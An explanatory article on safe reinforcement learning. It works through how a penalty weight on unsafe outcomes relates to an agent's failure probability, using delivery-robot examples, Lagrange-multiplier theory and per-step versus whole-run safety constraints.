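# Penalty weights for unsafe outcomes in reward functions: why they are hard to tune, and how the weight relates to the resulting safety level

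## What does it mean to put a safety penalty into a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Engineers use it to train robots, network controllers and, more recently, language models. Some of these systems can do damage while they work. For example, a delivery robot can run into a pedestrian. A common way to discourage this is to subtract points from the program's score each time it happens. The number of points is the penalty weight, w. Whoever chooses w usually starts from a limit on how often the harm may happen, for instance that no more than one trip in a hundred may end in a collision. But they can't tell from a penalty of 20 points alone how many trips in a hundred will end in one.

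### The basic vocabulary

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard terms in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step the agent receives a state, which describes its situation. A delivery robot's state might include its position, its battery charge and the locations of people nearby. The agent then picks an action, such as turning left. One step later it receives a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A policy may be random, assigning a probability to each available action in each state. Training means changing the policy based on the rewards.

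The designer chooses the rewards. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot that collects empty cans in an office earns 1 point for each can and loses 3 points whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. That 3 is already a penalty weight, because it means that one rescue cancels the reward for three cans. The people who have to rescue the robot might have chosen a different number.

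The agent's aim is a high total over time, which may mean giving up reward now for more later. Where the work falls into separate attempts, such as single delivery trips, each attempt is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards collected in it. Some tasks have no natural end, and there a plain sum could grow without limit. Designers therefore often multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

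return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. Penalties are discounted at the same rate, so a late crash lowers the return less than an early one. Most environments involve chance, so the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

### Subtracting for danger or paying for safety

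The safety term usually takes one of two forms. The more familiar one subtracts w in every unsafe state, meaning any situation the designer wants the agent never to enter:

new reward = task reward − w in an unsafe state, and the task reward alone elsewhere.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) analyses this form with a constant penalty chosen by the designer. It describes penalising failure as common practice in reinforcement learning and notes that practitioners set the size of the penalty by rule of thumb.

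The other form pays the agent for staying safe. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, write it as

r_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ wᵢ · 1(s ∈ Sᵢ)

Here r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and each Sᵢ is a set of states where the designer wants the agent to stay. 1(s ∈ Sᵢ) equals one while the agent is inside that set and zero otherwise. A designer can use several sets, each with its own weight, to weight avoiding the edge of a staircase differently from avoiding a flower bed.

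With a single safe set, rewarding safe steps is closely related to penalizing unsafe ones. Giving a reward of w for every safe step is the same as giving w for every step and subtracting w for the unsafe ones. If all episodes last N steps, the reward given at every step adds N × w to the return of every policy (without discounting), so it doesn't change how the policies rank. If episodes differ in length, the ranking can change. Suppose a robot receives 1 point per safe step and its trip ends at the customer's door. A safe route of 30 steps then collects 10 points more than a safe route of 20, with no added benefit, and a robot that never arrives collects even more. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* covers the general point in two exercises on adding a constant to every reward, one for a task that never ends and one for a task that does, such as running a maze.

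Subtracting a penalty from the reward can also go wrong, because a robot that stays in the depot incurs no penalties. Paternain and colleagues warn that large penalty weights can produce policies that are safe only because they never reach the goal.

When staying safe is the whole task, it matters little whether the reward function rewards safety or penalizes failure. The *Finite Markov Decision Processes* chapter gives the example of a cart that must keep a pole upright. The designer can give a reward of +1 for every step without a fall, or a reward of −1 for each fall and 0 otherwise, with discounting so that later falls count less. Either way, the best policy keeps the pole up for as long as possible.

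### What happens after the unsafe state

A designer must also decide whether the episode continues after an unsafe outcome. The can-collecting robot's episode does continue, because somebody recharges it, so it can run flat again and lose another 3 points. When episodes continue like this, the agent loses w for each unsafe step, so its expected total penalty is w times the expected number of unsafe steps (again without discounting).

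In robot navigation, the episode often ends at the first collision. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) trains a robot to move among pedestrians, with a reward of 5 points for reaching the goal and a penalty of 5 points for a collision, which ends the episode. The robot can therefore receive the penalty only once, and its average loss is w times the probability of a collision. A robot that crashes also misses the 5 points for reaching the goal, so it ends up 10 points below one that arrives at the same moment, a gap twice the nominal penalty. Discounting, however, reduces the effect of later collisions. With the paper's γ of 0.99, a crash at the last of the 180 permitted steps subtracts only about 0.8 points from the return measured from the start of the episode.

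*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a harsher variant. Once the agent enters an unsafe state, it stays there permanently and receives −C at every later step, regardless of its actions. The discounted penalty totals C/(1 − γ), or 100C when γ = 0.99. Setting C to 1 therefore penalizes the agent far more than a one-time penalty of 1 at the moment of a crash, so comparing weights between two systems requires knowing which rule each one uses.

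### The weights designers choose

Published penalty weights vary considerably, even among robots with similar jobs. *COLSON* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.25 for colliding with a pedestrian. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026), the goal is also worth 1 point, but the penalty is 0.5 for hitting a human and 0.05 for hitting an obstacle. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) uses 20 for both the goal reward and the collision penalty. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) lists collision penalties among the standard reward terms and notes that some designers set separate values for static obstacles, pedestrians and even different categories of people.

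The size of these numbers means nothing on its own, because multiplying every reward in a task by the same positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged. A penalty of 20 with a goal reward of 20 is no stricter than a penalty of 5 with a goal reward of 5. Even the ratio of penalty to goal reward can mislead, since most of these reward functions have other terms. The robot trained on internet videos earns 0.5 points for each metre it moves closer to its goal, so ten metres of progress earn 5 points, the same size as its collision penalty. The robot with the 20-point penalty earns 3.2 points per metre when it is clear of pedestrians, so ten metres earn 32 points, and its collision penalty is less than two thirds of that.

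Each term added to a reward brings another weight to balance. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of drones that serve as mobile-phone masts. Their reward is a weighted sum of a term for quality of service and deductions for energy use, collisions and breaches of other constraints. If the service weight is too high, the drones waste energy following users, and if the safety penalties are too weak, the trained policy may break the constraints. *ROSARL* (2023) describes many of the penalties in use as arbitrary, and adds that too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, while too large a one may slow learning.

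### Stating a limit instead

The designer can instead leave the reward alone and set a limit on unsafe behaviour. The task, called the constrained problem, is then to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that respect the limit. OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a set of test environments for safe learning, explains the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer fixes the fine before training, whereas in the constrained version the designer fixes an acceptable collision rate and the fine changes during training until the car meets that rate.

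A limit needs a quantity to apply to. The one that matters most to a designer who wants accident-free trips is the failure probability, p: the chance that an episode contains at least one unsafe state. The safety level is 1 − p. Both describe a whole episode, from first step to last. Paternain and colleagues define safety in the same way. They call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if the agent stays in the safe set throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ, and they point out that this is stricter than asking for the same probability at each step separately. Their constrained problem reads:

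maximise the expected return, subject to P(every state in the run is safe) ≥ 1 − δ

The number δ is the safety limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven ways of writing the constraint. One of them caps the expected number of unsafe steps, with later steps discounted. A robot that spends 50 steps of a single trip on a flower bed adds 50 to that count before discounting, whereas the trip counts as only one failure in the failure probability. According to the survey, a limit on the failure probability is hard to handle directly, so most methods use approximations or extra assumptions.

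A weight and a limit are two ways to specify safety, and it is hard to translate between them, whether to predict the safety level a given w will produce or to find the w that will produce a desired level. According to Paternain and colleagues, there is no straightforward relation between the weights and the probabilities of staying safe, and the right weights also depend on the task reward. The weight affects the failure probability only through the trained policy, whose behavior depends on the environment. Designers mostly learn the safety level after training. The robot trained on internet videos hit pedestrians in 3.7% of episodes and static obstacles in 1.9%. If each episode ended at its first collision, as in training, the failure probability was 5.6%, which nobody could have predicted from the 5-point penalty alone.

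### A robot with five routes

In an invented example, a delivery robot can take any of five routes to a customer. The faster routes earn more reward but run through busier streets. A crash ends the trip, and each route's expected reward already accounts for deliveries lost to crashes.

| Route | Expected reward | Failure probability (crash) | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
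| 2 | 9 | 4% | 96% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2% | 98% |
| 4 | 7 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% | 100% |

Choosing a route is the robot's only decision, so each route is a policy. The robot pays the penalty at most once per trip, and with no discounting its score is

score = expected reward − w × failure probability

With a weight of 20, route 2 has an expected penalty of 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 and a score of 9 − 0.8 = 8.2. If the designer instead adds a bonus of 20 for each safe trip rather than subtracting 20 for each crash, the score becomes 9 + 20 × 0.96 = 28.2, exactly 20 more. Every other route also gains 20, so the order of the routes does not change. The robot takes the route with the highest score, and changing the weight can change which route that is.

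The constrained problem needs no weight here. If the designer accepts crashes on at most 1% of trips, only routes 4 and 5 qualify, and the robot takes route 4 because it earns 7 and route 5 earns 4.

The designer of a real robot rarely has a table like this one, which would let them choose a route directly, without a penalty. The robot may have too many possible policies to list, and the designer does not know how the environment will respond to them, so the only way to estimate a policy's failure probability is to run it and count the crashes.

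## What does the penalty weight fix, if not the safety level?

The weight fixes an exchange rate between reward and risk. The robot in the five-route example scores each route by its expected reward minus w times its failure probability. It therefore prefers a riskier route A to a safer route B exactly when

reward(A) − reward(B) > w × (p(A) − p(B))

The robot accepts an extra failure probability Δp whenever doing so earns more than w × Δp in extra reward. With w = 20, each additional percentage point of crash risk has to earn more than 0.2 points. Moving from route 2 to route 1 adds six percentage points of risk, which raises the expected penalty by 1.2 points, and earns only 1 point, so the robot stays on route 2. Moving from route 4 to route 2 adds 3.5 percentage points of risk, which raises the expected penalty by 0.7 points, and earns 2 points, so the robot chooses route 2 over route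 4.

With a weight of 20, the robot crashes on 4% of its trips, but that rate depends on the city's streets as much as on the weight. With the weight unchanged, if the city opened a crash-free route worth 8.5 points, the robot would take it and never crash. If the city closed route 2 instead, the robot would switch to route 1 and crash on 10% of its trips.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, draw the same distinction for deep learning in general. They argue that a penalty coefficient sets the trade-off between the objective and the constraint, but not the level of the constraint.

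### Reading the exchange rate out of a reward function

An exchange rate can be checked against what people accept. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this for reward functions that other researchers had used to train driving agents. For each one they worked out the return of three outcomes: the car stays parked, the car completes its trip, or the car crashes halfway. They then looked for the probability of success, q, at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

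return(parked) = q × return(completed trip) + (1 − q) × return(crash)

At that probability the car completes q/(1 − q) trips per crash. Adding the half trip that ends in the crash and multiplying by the trip length gives a distance per collision, which is easy to compare with accident statistics.

Suppose a reward function gives 10 points for completing a 2 km trip, −40 for a crash halfway and 0 for staying parked. Driving and staying parked score the same on average when the probability q of completing a trip is 0.8, since 0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × 40. At that point the car completes four trips per crash, which is 4 × 2 + 1 = 9 km per crash. So even though the penalty is four times the reward, a car that crashes every 10 km scores higher than a parked one. To move the break-even point to 100,000 km per crash, the penalty would have to be about 500,000 points.

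Knox and colleagues could do the calculation for nine published reward functions. Seven of them gave the drive that crashes halfway a higher return than staying parked, so no crash rate was high enough to make driving worse than parking. The other two ranked the crash below parking, but even the stricter of these gave driving a higher return than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimated rate for drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. That estimate is rough, because the researchers multiplied the accident rate of teenage drivers by 37 to account for alcohol. One of the nine reward functions came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. Neither caveat is nearly enough to explain a factor of 2,000.

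The break-even distance marks only how bad the driving can get before it scores lower than leaving the car parked. It doesn't predict how often the trained car will crash. If the car can avoid collisions without losing any progress, the best policy will avoid them under even the mildest penalty, because a crash would lower the reward without adding any progress.

### Sweeping the weight over the five routes

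Since the invented city has only five routes, it is possible to work out what the robot does at every weight. The robot switches between two routes where the extra reward divided by the extra risk equals w:

- between routes 1 and 2 at (10 − 9) / (0.10 − 0.04) ≈ 16.7
- between routes 2 and 4 at (9 − 7) / (0.04 − 0.005) ≈ 57.1
- between routes 4 and 5 at (7 − 4) / (0.005 − 0) = 600

| Weight | Route taken | Expected reward | Failure probability |
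|---|---|---|---|
| below 16.7 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 16.7 to 57.1 | 2 | 9 | 4% |
| 57.1 to 600 | 4 | 7 | 0.5% |
| above 600 | 5 | 4 | 0% |

Route 3 does not appear, because at every weight either route 2 or route 4 scores higher.

The failure probability is a step function of the weight, so as the weight rises, it stays flat over long ranges and then drops suddenly. A designer who tries weights of 20, 30, 40 and 50 gets a 4% crash rate each time and could conclude that the penalty has no effect. Raising the weight from 57 to 58 then cuts the crash rate to an eighth of that. After that, the designer can multiply the weight by ten without changing the crash rate.

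A real robot has far more than five policies, so its safety level usually changes in smaller, more numerous steps as the weight changes, but the response can still be very uneven. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports a sweep in which performance and safety traded off much more abruptly when agents had to remove patterns than when they had to create them.

### A larger weight never makes the best policy less safe

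However uneven the steps are, they only go down. The proof takes a few lines. Take two weights, w₁ < w₂. Let R₁ and p₁ be the expected return, before penalties, and the failure probability of the best policy at w₁, and let R₂ and p₂ be the same quantities for the best policy at w₂. Each policy scores at least as well as the other at its own weight, so

R₁ − w₁p₁ ≥ R₂ − w₁p₂

R₂ − w₂p₂ ≥ R₁ − w₂p₁

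Adding these inequalities cancels the returns and leaves

(w₂ − w₁)(p₁ − p₂) ≥ 0

Since w₂ − w₁ is positive, p₁ must be at least as large as p₂. Raising the weight therefore either lowers the failure probability or leaves it unchanged.

Rearranging the same two inequalities gives a further result:

w₁(p₁ − p₂) ≤ R₁ − R₂ ≤ w₂(p₁ − p₂)

As the weight rises, the return therefore either falls or stays the same. If the failure probability changes, the reward the agent gives up per unit of risk removed lies between the old weight and the new one. For example, raising w from 20 to 100 moves the delivery robot from route 2 to route 4. The robot gives up 2 points of reward and removes 3.5 percentage points of risk, a rate of 2 / 0.035 ≈ 57.1, which lies between 20 and 100.

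The argument doesn't require smooth curves or a particular kind of environment, and it applies to a list of five routes as well as to a neural network with millions of parameters. But it assumes that the policy at each weight is optimal. Training often doesn't reach that optimum, so a measured crash rate may rise after the designer raises the weight. The argument also applies only to the quantity that w multiplies. If the reward function subtracts w for every unsafe step, the expected number of unsafe steps cannot rise with the weight, but the proof doesn't cover the chance of having at least one.

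### Every weight solves some constrained problem

A designer who picks a penalty weight is also solving a constrained problem, though perhaps not the intended one. This follows from a theorem in Hugh Everett's *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963), which considers how to divide limited resources among independent activities. Everett replaced the limit on each resource with a penalty equal to the amount used times a fixed weight, called the multiplier.

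*Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (Brooks and Geoffrion, 1966) states the theorem compactly. Let x° be a choice that maximises f(x) − Σ uᵢgᵢ(x), where f is the payoff, each gᵢ is the amount of a resource used, and the weights uᵢ are zero or more. Then x° also maximises f(x) among all choices that use no more of any resource than x° does. For a robot, the choice is a policy, the payoff is its expected return, and the only resource is failure probability, with weight w. If the best policy at weight w fails with probability p*, then no policy that fails with probability p* or less has a higher expected return.

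The proof is by contradiction. Suppose another policy had a higher return than the best policy at weight w and failed no more often. Its penalty would be no larger, so it would score higher at weight w than the best policy, which is impossible.

With w = 20, the delivery robot takes route 2 and crashes on 4% of trips. By the theorem, route 2 earns the most of all routes with a crash rate of 4% or less, which the table of routes confirms. The designer has therefore solved the constrained problem for a limit of 4%, but did not choose that limit and learns it only by solving the problem with w = 20 and then measuring the crash rate. If the intended limit was 1%, the answer is of little use.

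Everett called the method "fail-safe", meaning that it may not find a solution, but any solution it does find is a true one. A letter in *Operations Research* (*Letters to the Editor*, 1965) disputed this label for non-convex payoffs. It argued that each weighted problem then has an immediate solution, but there seemed to be no way to combine the solutions into a reasonable approximation of the answer. This objection does not contradict the theorem. Every weight still gives the right answer for the level it reaches, but the levels that weights can reach may be far from the one the designer asked for. Brooks and Geoffrion also warn that for many practical problems no multiplier reaches the stated limit exactly.

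Brooks and Geoffrion draw an iterative procedure from Everett's paper. The designer guesses a multiplier, perhaps from experience with a similar problem, and solves the problem with that multiplier as the penalty on resource use. If the amount of each resource used is close enough to its limit, the designer stops, and otherwise chooses a new multiplier and repeats. With a single weight, the crash rate is monotonic in the weight, so the designer raises the weight if the crash rate is above the limit and lowers it if the rate is well below. A limit can also be so loose that it needs no penalty. If the designer accepts crashes on 15% of trips, the robot with w = 0 already complies by taking route 1.

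In reinforcement learning, the "solve" step means training an agent. Ramirez and colleagues show how much training the loop took in a related setting, where they wanted a neural network to keep no more than half of its parameters. They started with one coefficient that left 25% of the parameters and another that left 85%, then repeatedly halved the interval between the two coefficients. It took seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of the target.

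In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) build the adjustment into the learning algorithm. They define risk as the probability of entering an error state and combine it with the policy's ordinary value in a weighted sum. Here too, the designer sets the acceptable risk, and the algorithm adapts the weight to find a policy that stays within that limit and still performs well. They tested it on a tank that feeds a distillation column and receives random inflows.

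### The weight as the slope of the trade-off curve

The exchange rate also has a geometric meaning. Write V(p) for the best return attainable at failure probability p, so that a graph of V is the trade-off curve. An agent with weight w then ends up at the p that maximises

V(p) − w × p

Suppose the curve is smooth and flattens out as p grows, so that each additional bit of risk adds less reward than the one before. The agent then does best at the point where the slope of the curve equals w. It gains from taking more risk while the slope is greater than w, because the added reward exceeds the added penalty, and from taking less risk once the slope is below w.

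For a curve of V(p) = 20√p, for example, the slope is 10/√p. Setting this equal to w and solving gives p = (10/w)²:

| Weight | Failure probability | Return before penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 4 |
| 100 | 1% | 2 |
| 200 | 0.25% | 1 |

Doubling the weight divides the failure probability by four here only because of the square root, and a curve of another shape would give a different rule. Ramirez and colleagues note more generally that the relationship between a coefficient and the resulting constraint value is often nonlinear, so the effect of an adjustment is hard to predict even within a single task.

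The designer can also start from a limit and read the multiplier from the same slope. The multiplier λ that produces a limit of 1% is 100, so relaxing the limit to 1.1% raises the best return by about 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The textbook appendix *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* explains, under the heading of shadow prices, that the multipliers give the rate at which the best attainable value changes as the limit changes. Brooks and Geoffrion call the multipliers in linear problems "dual prices".

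Interpreting the multiplier as the value of an extra unit of the resource assumes a single decision-maker. According to *The Lagrange multiplier is not the shadow value of the limiting resource*, when several agents interact strategically, the multiplier no longer equals that value for any one of them. This could apply to delivery robots competing on the same streets.

The five routes are isolated points rather than a smooth curve, but the thresholds are still slopes. On a graph of reward against risk, the line from route 5 to route 4 has a slope of 600, the line from route 4 to route 2 has a slope of 57.1, and the line from route 2 to route 1 has a slope of 16.7. Any weight between two neighbouring slopes selects the route where those two lines meet, which is why the sweep has long flat stretches.

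Paternain and colleagues prove that varying the weights traces out the same trade-off curve as varying the limits. Their result covers limits on the discounted time an agent spends in its safe sets. It assumes that the agent can use any policy, including random ones, and that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. Under these conditions, a designer loses nothing in principle by working with weights, but Paternain and colleagues say that stating the limit is often considerably simpler. To turn a limit of 1% into a weight, the designer needs the slope of the trade-off curve at 1%. Measuring that slope means finding the best policies with failure probabilities close to 1%, and a designer who had those policies would no longer need the weight.

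### Why a weight does not transfer

The safety level at a given slope depends on the curve, so anything that changes the curve changes the safety level that a given weight produces. The simplest such change is a change of units. Suppose the delivery company starts counting rewards in cents instead of ten-cent pieces, which multiplies all the task rewards by 10, but doesn't update the penalty. Every threshold in the sweep is then ten times as high, at about 167, 571 and 6,000. A robot with w = 60, which used to take route 4, now takes route 1, and its crash rate rises from 0.5% to 10%.

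A real increase in the task reward has the same effect as a change of units. OpenAI point out that if their self-driving car earns enough per trip, a fixed fine per collision no longer prevents reckless driving, which may even become more profitable than careful driving. On the smooth curve above, doubling the task reward quadruples the failure probability at any given weight. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) addresses this sensitivity by adding a step to its algorithm that makes tuning independent of the relative scales of reward and cost.

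The effect of a given weight also depends on the agent's skill. Suppose a novice robot earns an average of 10 points per trip before penalties but crashes on half its trips. With w = 60, its average score is 10 − 30 = −20, so it does better to stay in the depot, where it scores 0. Once it has learned to drive well enough to crash on only 10% of trips, its average score is 10 − 6 = 4, and it does better to go out. Knox and colleagues discuss this as an argument for lenient collision penalties, since a strict penalty may teach an unskilled agent not to move. They reply that the reward function should reflect the risk that is acceptable in the real world, whatever the agent's current skill. A designer who needs leniency early in training can start with a small collision weight and gradually raise it to its proper value.

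Ramirez and colleagues conclude that coefficients rarely carry over from one problem to another because their effect depends on the scale and shape of the functions. A coefficient that works for one network architecture or task may fail for another. Tuning is even harder with several constraints because the designer has to choose all the coefficients together. They think a limit carries over better because it is stated in the units of the outcome.

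A weight can stop working even in the same city, with the same robot and the same units. Suppose roadworks slow down route 4 and cut its expected reward from 7 to 6, while its crash risk stays at 0.5%. With w = 60, route 4 now scores 6 − 0.3 = 5.7, while route 2 still scores 9 − 2.4 = 6.6. The robot goes back to route 2, and its crash probability rises from 0.5% to 4%, even though no street has become more dangerous and the penalty is unchanged. To get the robot back onto route 4, the designer would have to notice the change and raise the weight above 100. If the designer had instead limited the crash probability to 1%, only routes 4 and 5 would qualify, as before, and the robot would stay on route 4 because it earns 6 points and route 5 earns 4.

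## How does a penalty per unsafe step relate to the chance of a fully safe run?

In the five-route example, a crash ended the trip. When an episode instead continues after an unsafe state, the expected total penalty is proportional to the expected number of unsafe steps. Two agents can have the same expected number of unsafe steps but very different chances of finishing an episode without any.

Suppose two delivery robots make trips of 100 steps, and a step is unsafe if the robot is in a cycle lane. The stalling robot keeps out of the lane on 99% of its trips, but on the other 1% it breaks down there for 10 steps. The corner-cutting robot never breaks down, but it crosses the lane for one step on 10% of its trips.

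| | Stalling robot | Corner-cutting robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 1% | 10% |
| Unsafe steps on a failed trip | 10 | 1 |
| Expected unsafe steps per trip | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected penalty at w = 20 | 2 | 2 |

The two penalties are equal at every weight, so the robots' task rewards alone decide which one scores higher. The general relation is

expected unsafe steps = failure probability × average number of unsafe steps in a failed episode

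The designer sets the penalty per unsafe step, so the total penalty for a failed trip depends on how many unsafe steps it contains. At w = 20, the stalling robot loses 200 points per failed trip and the corner-cutting robot loses 20.

Raising the weight can make fully safe runs rarer. Suppose the stalling robot earns 10 points per trip, and an alternative policy earns 9.5 and crosses the lane for one step on 5% of trips. At w = 5, the stalling robot scores 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 and the alternative 9.5 − 0.25 = 9.25. At w = 20, the stalling robot scores 8 and the alternative 8.5, so the agent switches to the alternative. The expected number of unsafe steps falls by half, as it should, but the failure probability rises from 1% to 5%.

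Counting unsafe steps is reasonable when harm builds up over time, as it does for cyclists waiting behind a stalled robot, but it is a poor measure when the first contact does the damage. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, make the same objection to limits on the expected amount of unsafe behaviour, which can allow violations in every episode if each one is small enough.

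### From a per-step average to a guarantee

A limit on the average can still guarantee a safety level if it is strict enough. Paternain and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 1, which gives a condition for a policy to be (1 − δ)-safe. For an episode of N steps, the result is:

if the average over all steps of P(state is safe) ≥ 1 − δ/N, then P(every state is safe) ≥ 1 − δ

The proof adds up the chances of being unsafe at each step. If the average chance per step is at most δ/N, the N chances sum to at most δ. By the union bound, the probability that at least one step is unsafe is never larger than this sum, so the failure probability is also at most δ. The sum can be larger than the failure probability because it counts an episode with three unsafe steps three times instead of once.

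For 99% safety over 100 steps, δ is 0.01 and N is 100, so an average per-step safety of 1 − 0.01/100 = 99.99% is enough. For 1,000-step trips, it is 99.999%. In both cases, the robot may spend an average of at most one step per hundred trips in the cycle lane.

The condition is a sum over steps, like an ordinary return, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can work with it. But it is useful only if some policy meets it. Paternain and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that some available policy is (1 − δ/N)-safe over the whole run. In the example, a designer who wants a 99% chance of a fully safe run needs a task in which some policy can achieve 99.99%.

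The union bound also applies across several hazards. In their navigation test, Paternain and colleagues require 99.9% safety separately for each of five obstacles. Meeting all five requirements guarantees only that the agent avoids every obstacle with probability at least 99.5%.

### Why the condition is often stricter than necessary

The stalling robot has exactly a 99% chance of a fully safe run, but its average per-step safety is 99.9%, so it has ten times as many unsafe steps as the condition allows. A designer who relied on the condition would reject this robot even though it meets the limit.

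Chen and colleagues add a bound in the other direction. A (1 − δ)-safe policy must have an average per-step safety of at least 1 − δ, because its fully safe episodes alone contribute that much. For a target of 99% over 100 steps, the two results together leave a wide gap:

| Average per-step safety | Is the run at least 99% safe? |
|---|---|
| below 99% | no |
| from 99% up to 99.99% | the average can't settle it |
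| 99.99% or more | yes |

Both robots have an average of 99.9%. The stalling robot meets the 99% target and the corner-cutting robot misses it by nine percentage points.

The condition overshoots the safety target by more when unsafe steps cluster. If each step were unsafe with probability 0.01%, independently of the others, the failure probability over 100 steps would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.995%, almost exactly the 1% bound. But physical failures tend to cluster, because a robot standing in a lane at one step is likely to be there at the next. If every failure lasts ten steps, the condition forces the failure probability down to 0.1%, a tenth of what the designer asked for.

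That extra caution can cost reward. Chen and colleagues bound the loss:

0 ≤ best return under the whole-run limit − best return under the per-step condition ≤ λ × δ × (N − 1)/N

λ is the multiplier of the per-step condition, the rate at which the best return rises as the condition loosens. The bound comes from loosening the required average from 1 − δ/N to 1 − δ, a change of δ(N − 1)/N. The looser requirement admits every (1 − δ)-safe policy, so its best return is at least as high as the best return under the whole-run limit. Each equal step of loosening raises the best return by no more than the previous step did, so the total gain is at most λ times the change. With λ = 200, δ = 0.01 and N = 100, the designer gives up at most 1.98 points of return.

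The result assumes that the agent can represent any policy. A small δ also does not guarantee a small loss, because λ depends on δ, as Chen and colleagues point out, and is larger where safety is hard to achieve.

### What discounting does

With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 100 incurred 50 steps ahead counts as only 100 × 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 7.7.

| Steps until a penalty of 100 | Value at γ = 0.95 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
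|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9 | 90.4 |
| 50 | 7.7 | 60.5 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 36.6 |

Suppose a robot can earn 10 points immediately by turning into a street with no way out, where it is certain to incur the 100-point penalty 50 steps later. At γ = 0.95, discounting reduces that penalty to about 7.7 points, so the turn is worth about 2.3 points and the robot takes it. Discounting shrinks later task rewards at the same rate, so it doesn't change the relative weight of a reward and a danger that occur at the same time. It distorts choices that bring reward early and danger late.

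Paternain and colleagues interpret a discounted sum as the expected ordinary sum, apart from a constant factor, over a run that ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. At γ = 0.95 such a run lasts 20 steps on average. The agent therefore gives little weight to a danger 50 steps away because the run would probably be over by then, although a real robot's trip doesn't end at random.

Their Theorem 2 extends the guarantee to discounted problems, but only up to a horizon H that the designer chooses. The condition amounts to

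Σ γᵗ × P(unsafe at step t) ≤ δ × γᴴ

and it guarantees that the agent stays safe through step H with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof resembles that of Theorem 1. Every step up to H has a discount of at least γᴴ, so dividing by γᴴ shows that the undiscounted chances up to step H sum to at most δ, and the union bound does the rest.

The condition guarantees nothing beyond step H. With γ = 0.95, the value used in Paternain and colleagues' navigation test, a designer who wants 99% safety for 50 steps must keep the discounted sum below about 0.00077. A policy that is certain to enter an unsafe state at step 140 but is safe at every other step meets this limit, since 0.95¹⁴⁰ ≈ 0.00076. Extending the horizon to 100 steps lowers the limit to about 0.00006. As with Theorem 1, a solution is guaranteed to exist only if a much safer policy is available. For the 50-step horizon, that policy must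 have a probability of about 99.996% of staying safe throughout an endless run.

### Training on the whole-run probability directly

A designer could avoid the per-step average by training the agent on the probability of a fully safe run. The obstacle was technical. Policy-gradient methods, a standard family of training algorithms, need to know which small change in the policy's parameters raises a given quantity fastest. For the return, a well-known formula gives this direction, called the gradient:

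gradient of the return = E[ Σ Rₜ × ∇log π(Aₜ | Sₜ) ]

Rₜ is the reward from step t to the end of the episode, and ∇log π(Aₜ | Sₜ) is the change that makes the chosen action more likely. Actions followed by high reward therefore become more probable. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived the counterpart for safety:

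gradient of P(every state is safe) = E[ Σ G × ∇log π(Aₜ | Sₜ) ]

G equals one if the whole episode is safe and zero otherwise, so even a careful action at step 90 gets no credit if the robot entered the lane at step 3.

This makes learning slow, because an unsafe episode contributes nothing to the safety part of the update. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being safe, only about 13% of 200-step episodes are fully safe and contribute to it. In the 2022 tests, an agent had to cross a field with five circular obstacles in 20 steps. The researchers trained it for up to 2,000,000 episodes, with fixed weights between 0.5 and 14 on the probability of a fully safe run. Larger weights produced safer agents with lower rewards. Although the weight now applied to the safety of the whole run instead of individual steps, the researchers still had to run each trained agent for 1,000 test episodes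 to measure its safety level.

Chen and colleagues (2023) improve the estimate by replacing the pass-or-fail result of the remaining steps with a learned probability that those steps will be safe. If the robot is safe for 15 steps and then crashes, the first 15 actions still contribute to the update. Chen and colleagues prove that this makes the safety factor less noisy, but acknowledge that the proof leaves out the ∇log π term, so they have only an intuition that the full gradient is also less noisy. In the navigation test, an algorithm adjusted the weight to reach 95% safety. The weight settled at about 20 with the original estimate and about 10 with the new one, so it depended on how the agent was trained even when the task and target were the same.

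They also compared fixed weights on the two quantities. At the same measured safety level, agents trained on the whole-run probability had a higher average return than agents trained on the per-step count, as the bound on the two returns suggests. The weights ranged from 10 to 50 for the whole-run probability and from 40 to 250 for the per-step count.

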